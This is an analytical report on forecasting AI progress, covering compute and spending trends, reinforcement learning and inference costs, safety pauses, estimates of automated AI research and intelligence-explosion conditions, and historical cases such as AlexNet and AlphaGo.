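More efficient chips make compute cheaper, but spending has still had to rise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Laboratories have relied largely on investors for this money, because they spend more than they earn. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept quadrupling every year from its late-2026 level of about $40 billion a year, it would reach $41 trillion in five years, more than the US economy now produces in a year. This growth has to slow before then unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

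Growth in compute and research effort may slow well before anyone runs out of money. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that, while returns were uncertain, investors would fund one expansion at a time and see what the resulting products earned before deciding on the next, rather than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each round takes longer than the last.

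In an earlier forecast, from 2024, Epoch AI estimated that, considering only chip supply, a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations could be possible by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest known run in 2025, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If that figure grew fivefold each year for five more years, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰, which is above the central estimate but within the range. The recent growth in training compute could thus continue for several years, though probably not for a decade.

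### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, which delays month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, rests on the assumption that better algorithms come from experimental compute alone. If experimental and training compute also grow at the same rate, then:

*growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute*

Here *s* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent, and *r* is the return to research. Compute appears twice because it allows both bigger training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms. Since the horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at fairly constant rates between 2018 and 2025, *s* should be constant too.

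Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. But the line flattened somewhat among the largest models, and the Qwen horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. They do not consider the test decisive.

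The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the rate planned for 2029–2030. In this scenario compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The ability to do tasks that take a month is delayed by four years at 50 per cent reliability and by seven at 80 per cent. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halved, a milestone two years away would take four years, and one six years away would take twelve.

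The delays are longer if the flattening among the largest models is real. A week-long horizon at 50 per cent reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the projection changes it less. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's own researchers expected a milder effect: limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms would partly make up for it. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute, which rules out most of that offset.

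The calendar dates are also out of date. They are based on horizons doubling every seven months, but a more recent analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a doubling time of around three months. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth did not speed up to match. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which horizons grow strictly in proportion to compute, so something else, probably reinforcement learning, must have contributed. A slowdown in compute would still remove one cause of progress, but the size of the delay is much less certain than the formula suggests.

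### When fast-growing compute is bad news

OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest machine learning projects had been doubling about every three months. Many people took this as a reason to expect very capable systems sooner. In a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

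People already knew how much AI had improved, so if that improvement took more compute than they thought, each increase in compute must have achieved less. Suppose a score rose by 12 points and observers believed that compute had doubled twice. They would credit each doubling with 6 points. If compute had really doubled four times, each doubling added only 3. Such rapid growth in compute would also be harder to sustain, so progress should slow soon and leave AI less advanced than people had hoped.

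Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading, since researchers in other fields usually worry when results require ever more spending. In the pharmaceutical industry, progress has stayed flat despite exponentially growing budgets, a pattern known as Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards).

Garfinkel also described an exception. If AI needs a particular amount of compute to match the human brain, faster growth in compute means reaching that threshold sooner, even if each doubling before then achieves little. But a forecaster would need independent evidence showing where the threshold is and that reaching it would be nearly enough to match the brain. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all of this.

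The pessimistic reading proved only half right over the next few years. A three-month doubling time is 16× a year, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, so growth did slow. But few people would call the progress since then underwhelming. Compute still grew very quickly by the standards of other industries, and developers used it for large language models, which yielded more than the projects of 2018. Garfinkel's argument is still a good reason not to count fast-growing inputs as extra evidence on top of the progress they produced.

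### How much recent progress cost

Toby Ord makes the same argument about reasoning models in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He attributes much of their improvement to increases in the compute used for reinforcement learning and in inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers a question. He argues that neither can keep growing cheaply.

Ord starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's later results for o3 roughly fit this pattern.

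Developers could afford such increases because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training for o1 and 10 per cent as much for o3, so the tenfold increase raises the total cost by less than a tenth. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before these cheap increases ended.

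Longer reasoning is also expensive, and the company or its customers pay for it every time they use the model. A company pays for training only once and can spread the cost over all its users.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these costs fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used around 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

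The reply also questions the 10,000× figure. OpenAI's graphs contain only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as another. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's graphs would reduce Ord's 10,000× to 100×, so a better method could remove most of the problem. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently when it was such a small part of the total cost.

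Falling prices affect how soon a capability becomes affordable. They matter less at the frontier, where a developer has to pay the initial price of doing something no model has done before. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence that frontier agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replaced.

Redwood Research came to the opposite conclusion. In its analysis, the cost of a task at each frontier model's 50 per cent time horizon did not rise relative to what a person would charge. Horizons also grew almost as fast when the analysis counted only attempts that cost a small fraction of what human labour would, as little as one thirty-second. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a week-long job costs more than an hour-long one for people too, so a higher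 total bill shows that progress comes from spending more on inference only if the bill rises faster than the human cost.

The evidence on inference currently favours Ord's critics, but his point about reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. By his estimate, developers increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and nobody can repeat that from today's level. A forecaster who extends the trend from these years assumes that better reinforcement learning methods, or some other cheap source of improvement, will replace that growth.

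### Deliberate pauses

All these forecasts assume that laboratories use as much compute and labour as they can get. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work over safety concerns, although they had the chips and staff to continue, and nobody could have predicted these pauses from trends in costs or chip supply.

A single pause need not matter much in the long run. In the earlier example, where effort triples every year and the return is 1, a laboratory that stopped all research for a month would resume a month behind. But if chips and new staff kept arriving during the pause, it would have more of them when it resumed, and a year after the pause began it would be only about 11 days behind. After a six-month pause, it would be three months behind at the one-year mark and one month behind at the two-year mark. If investors responded by delaying new data centres, however, the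 laboratory would not catch up in this way.

Repeated pauses slow the growth of research effort more if they take up a growing share of the time. Suppose a laboratory's resources triple in a year, but safety problems that used to cause no delays now stop its work for half of every month. Its effective research effort has grown only 1.5×. This could happen if more capable systems need longer checks before each new stage of training.

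The effect of a pause also depends on what the laboratory pauses. If it delays a release, its research can continue, but its progress will appear to stall in any record based on release dates. A laboratory that stops training can still appear to make progress by releasing a model it has already finished. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which then had the highest scores on its capabilities index. Both companies were evidently still releasing new models, but release dates alone don't show how much research time they lost to the pauses.

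## Whether AI that does AI research will change the pace

A laboratory can't triple its staff every year for long, but it may not have to if AI systems can do the research. Better algorithms would make AI more capable, and it would then find still better algorithms. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop could also fade out. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them, or research may run short of something AI can't supply, such as compute for experiments.

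If AI systems can do AI research, they could add a great deal of labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model generates roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI's chips could therefore match the output of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. Today's systems still fail at some research tasks that people can do.

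### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with outside inputs fixed, in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. Three of them, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1*

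Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, which means that after each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, it takes 1 per cent more research effort to keep up the same pace. The pace rises only if the improved AI adds more than 1 per cent to research effort.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By comparing scores with training compute, they estimate that 1 per cent better algorithms add about 0.065 points to a model's score. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so the corresponding elasticity is 6.5. If 0.065 points must add 1 per cent to research effort for the loop to sustain itself, a whole point must add about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

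The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. They also think each point has been adding more than it used to. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

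This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, and therefore on the rate of software progress. The table shows how much research effort would have had to rise over the 16 points, with its growth held at 3× a year.

| Software gain per year | Return to research | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (rough estimate for fixed compute) | 0.37 | About 790× |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | About 12× |
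| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | About 3.2× |

With Ho's rate, a true fourfold rise in research effort would be enough, but the fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4× to 2×. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, the model at the end of the 16 points.

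Labour is also only one input to research. If it makes up a third of spending, as in the earlier example, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. This increase falls short in every row of the table.

Researchers disagree about how much the pace of progress depends on labour. Anthropic has said that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, a much lower requirement. By that estimate, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace.

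The 6.5 figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measured how capability responds to compute and assumed that it responds equally to better algorithms, which overstates the effect of algorithms if their gains depend on scale. Research effort may also now be growing faster than 3× a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1.

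The calculation also leaves out a feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop could speed up progress even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues exclude it partly because it works more slowly.

### What full automation would change

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the effective number of AI researchers, because the laboratory can run twice as many copies or train better ones. If AI did all the research, research effort would therefore rise exactly as fast as efficiency. The last two elasticities would then multiply to 1, and the condition would be met whenever the return to research is above 1.

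In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that it may well do so. They conclude from past research that AI systems that improve AI software could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so the papers' agreement on this point is not independent evidence.

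Chan and colleagues cite later estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of the areas include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each area, so the estimates could be too high or too low if much of the progress came from people in neighbouring fields.

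From the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation:

1. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months.
2. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.
3. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

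By then software would be 512 times as efficient. The result depends heavily on the return to research, which is about 1.4 in this calculation. If extra labour sped up research less, so that the return was 1.09, a tenfold acceleration would take 37 doublings of efficiency and about five and a half years. Software would have to become more than 100 billion times as efficient, and it may reach its limits long before that.

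Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, sees errors in both directions in older estimates of the return on research. They assume that software improves 3× a year, and his own guess of 10× would raise them considerably. But they also include gains that depend on scale, which AI researchers working with fixed training compute could not repeat. Ho suspects that methods that help at the same scale are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more of them already.

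After looking into scale dependence, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before. He expects automated research to speed up progress, but puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at only about 15 per cent. His argument applies less to improvements in data. AI systems might improve quickly by building better reinforcement learning environments, unless those also turn out to help mainly in large models.

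### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Even millions of AI systems doing research may achieve little if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. How much this would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance through better-chosen and better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is added.

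Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a laboratory gets 1,000 times more labour but no more compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, the laboratory's research effort rises about 330-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort cannot more than double, however much labour is added, and if it is zero, research effort does not rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, the laboratories should have shifted their spending strongly towards compute. They did, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

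Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because small ones reveal too little about what works at the frontier. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew so quickly. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they could not easily use labour instead. This time the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

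Both results rest on weak data, with only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio does not matter as long as it stayed constant. If it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because that model depends on the number of experiments a laboratory can run, which the assumption holds fixed.

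The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which compute would be a bottleneck.

Eth and Davidson suggest that AI research could get around the bottleneck if experiments keep getting faster as AI improves. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. Whitfill and Wu's second model shows why this might not help. If algorithms become twice as efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs half the compute. But if the laboratory uses the improvement to train a model with twice the effective compute, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier model's effective compute needs as much physical compute as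 before.

The disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But researchers already use scaling laws to predict large runs from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve such predictions. If AI got steadily better at making them, the number of useful experiments could grow even with fixed compute.

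Training time is a separate constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, however quickly AI comes up with ideas for the next one. Laboratories could improve an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that would bring.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI might also speed up progress on only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities. AI can practise easily where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. It may therefore get rapidly better at optimising code and raising benchmark scores, while judgement and learning in unfamiliar situations improve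 at the old rate.

Such an acceleration could mislead people forecasting AGI. Language models would become more efficient faster than ever, but the work that AI still couldn't do would not become easier at the same rate. There are already signs of this gap. When Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. Narrow progress could still spread to other work if, for example, AI discovered a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

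Progress may also speed up for a while and then slow down, because AI helps with only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, divided equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total to 55 units, an overall gain of 1.8×. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring the overall gain above 2×.

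A spurt can also end because a method has little room to improve, as with code that already uses half of a chip's capacity. AI may at first contribute most to this kind of optimization, because testing whether code runs faster takes much less compute than testing a new architecture.

In a METR experiment, researchers set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already worked hard to make faster. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept making progress, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive. If they hold more generally, running many more copies of the same AI adds less than the estimate of 20 million researchers implies.

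### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

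Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such a measurement and that using AI to assess AI's work carries its own risks. Even a perfect measurement of AI's share of the work would not directly give the speedup. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed set of tasks instantly and people did the rest one after another, the whole set would go only 1.35 times faster. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that the work also changes once AI is available.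 A laboratory might have AI run hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise AI's share of the work a lot even if progress hardly changed.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, with people directing it, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This describes the difficulty of the tasks but leaves open how much faster the company's research has become. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of labour across the industry: AI proposes and tests ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

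OpenAI also tests its models on AI research tasks such as running experiments and repairing research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, warns against treating the score as progress towards runaway self-improvement. OpenAI has not published all the tasks or their weights, and the test measures how well a model takes part in research, not whether each improved model is better at making the next improvement.

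### Whether the pace has risen

Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the capabilities index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A later acceleration could also come from a new method or bigger models.

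Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was an ambiguous case. The size of the acceleration depends on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the model, found that Anthropic's trend on the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break came with Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also seems to belong to a new tier of larger models, so the jump might not last.

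In August Anthropic reported that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The writer Ramez Naam went further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), arguing that the rate of progress had not risen. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had also adjusted Mythos Preview's score to make it comparable with public scores and found a smaller jump, although *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this adjustment contains errors.

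METR reached a different conclusion in November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included scores for three internal models more capable than any the public had seen. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024, so the earlier speedup from reasoning models should not explain much of the difference.

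METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study, was about to sell shares to the public, and removed the most useful evidence from the published report. The company might have good commercial reasons for the redactions, since the evidence could help competitors, but the redactions make the 80 per cent figure much harder to rely on than the doubling. Anthropic has also become less confident that it is below its own threshold. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes an Anthropic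 filing that says the company "may imminently meet" it.

Some sceptics quoted in the essay attribute Anthropic's progress to its fast-growing spending on compute. That could explain why progress is fast, but it could explain a doubling of the pace only if compute growth had also sped up, and METR says growth in training compute did not. The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, so progress may have sped up only on those.

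If the doubling is real, the effect on research must be more than twofold. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that AI assistance does not directly provide more chips or data. In the earlier example, compute grows 4× a year and software improves 3×, so effective compute grows 12×. Doubling the pace means effective compute grows 12², or 144×, a year. If compute still grows only 4×, software has to improve 36× a year, which is more than three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. The 10,000-fold gain from earlier sections would then take 1.9 years instead of 3.7.

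Even so, a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, and METR's estimate can't show what would have happened with fixed inputs. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to key stages of training entirely on its own.

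A more direct test would be to let an AI system improve itself and see whether the new version is better at making further improvements. Huxiu describes roughly this kind of experiment with a system called AIDE². In eight days without human intervention, AIDE² produced seven successive improved versions of itself, which also did better on tasks it had not seen. The experiment did not establish that later versions were better than earlier ones at improving the system.

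## What earlier changes of method did to trends and forecasts

People have tracked algorithmic progress for decades, and in several fields the leading method changed during that time. These cases give some idea of how far, and in which direction, an extrapolation can be wrong when the method changes.

### Long records from other fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered performance records from six areas of computing. Overall, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware.

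| Area | Rate of progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | None, as the competitions fix the hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
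| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Operations research | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None in those cases |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

The table has seven rows because one of the six areas, game playing, covers both chess and Go. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

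If Moore's law gives a 32× gain in a decade, algorithms that contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much on a logarithmic scale gave a gain of 6× to 32×, or 1.2× to 1.4× a year. This is far below the 3× a year usually quoted for language models.

Even this range is probably too high for a typical algorithm, because people write about problems where progress has been fast, and the physics figures come from reports that may have been meant to showcase fast-improving software. Surveys of logic solvers on problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress than competitions planned in advance did. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, took a wider sample and found that about half of all algorithm families had barely improved. Those that did improve often matched or beat Moore's law, at least on moderately large problems.

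The machine learning entry shows how trends can mislead. Grace published the report in December 2013, more than a year after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Yet the overall record still suggested diminishing returns, partly because accuracy was measured in percentages. Going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy halves the errors, but on a graph it looks no bigger than going from 50 to 51.

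### How often technologies jump

A later AI Impacts project looked for sudden jumps in technology of every kind. The researchers studied 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a new class of superconductors (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

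About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. That share is an upper limit because the researchers went looking for jumps and, according to Discover, offered $50 to $500 for good examples. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

For forecasting, the changes in growth rate that accompanied jumps may be the more useful finding. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Superconductors improved slowly for decades until 1986, when researchers discovered the first of the new materials. The record temperature then rose from about 30 to about 125 kelvin within two years. Grace describes the link between jumps and new growth rates as a quick observation that needs checking.

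Some jumps came from steady progress that the trend did not include. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when the first non-stop flight made the trip about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but this did not affect the record until one could fly the whole distance. Forecasters could have anticipated the jump by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not by extrapolating from the speed of ships.

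Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, jumped ten years or more ahead of its earlier pace. Progress in chess was so smooth that a 2008 program stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

### Image recognition in 2012

In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent, while every other team still mislabelled more than 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend if one extrapolates the error rate itself, four if one uses its logarithm and six if one uses its reciprocal. The earlier trend covered only two years, which is too short to show which scale is right.

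The trend also became steeper after AlexNet. In the year before it, the best error rate had fallen by less than a tenth. It then fell by about a third every year, to 4.5 per cent by 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. A forecaster who adjusted for the jump but assumed the old rate of improvement would soon have underestimated progress again.

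Researchers switched to deep learning quickly. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that plots contest results, shows only one or two deep-learning entries in 2012, but a year later almost all entries used it. The method was old. Yann LeCun, who had worked on such networks since the 1980s, described AlexNet in an email quoted by Grace as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". He credited its win to very efficient code for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying things out.

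The trend therefore broke when an existing algorithm got enough compute and data to overtake its rivals, much as aeroplanes overtook ships. Deep learning had already broken the trend in speech recognition in 2011, but as late as 2016 it had given no clear boost to the language tasks with records long enough to check. A forecaster relying on those records would have had little reason to expect today's language models.

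### AlphaGo in 2016

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Many people thought this had come a decade early. Just before the match with Lee, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of the apparent jump came from spending more on the problem.

The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, used slightly fewer than 48 processors and no graphics chips. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, the program's rating ranged from about 2,200 Elo points, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. On the smallest set-up, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, it was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas a rival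 project at Facebook had one or two.

Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests. Nobody ran the reverse test of giving Crazy Stone 280 graphics chips. In Grace's data, each doubling of hardware improved older Go programs less than the one before, so they might have gained little from AlphaGo's machines. If so, the new method mattered a great deal, because it could use that much hardware to play better. Like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, this benefit would be hard to see in a small test.

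Forecasts of the event varied widely. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected it to take another ten years. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five at most. The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who simply extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs. He predicted in 2011 that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

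Yamashita's forecast was accurate partly by luck, because a later burst of progress roughly cancelled out a slowdown after 2011. Brundage thinks an extrapolation updated to include the slowdown would have given a later date. The burst came when programs with neural networks improved quickly in the months before AlphaGo, and DeepMind added far more hardware and staff than anyone had used before.

Brundage also extrapolated the relationship between graphics chips and Elo points to the longer thinking time of the match with Lee and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won four of the five games, but DeepMind had also improved the program in the meantime, so the result doesn't show how much the extra thinking time contributed.

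### Reasoning models from 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute the new kind of training was worth:

1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. They used the curve to find how much compute would match o1's score.
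3. They divided this by the compute behind GPT-4o, probably the model from which OpenAI made o1.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9×. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a gain of between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute. A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress if software normally improves 3× a year, or one year if it improves 10× a year.

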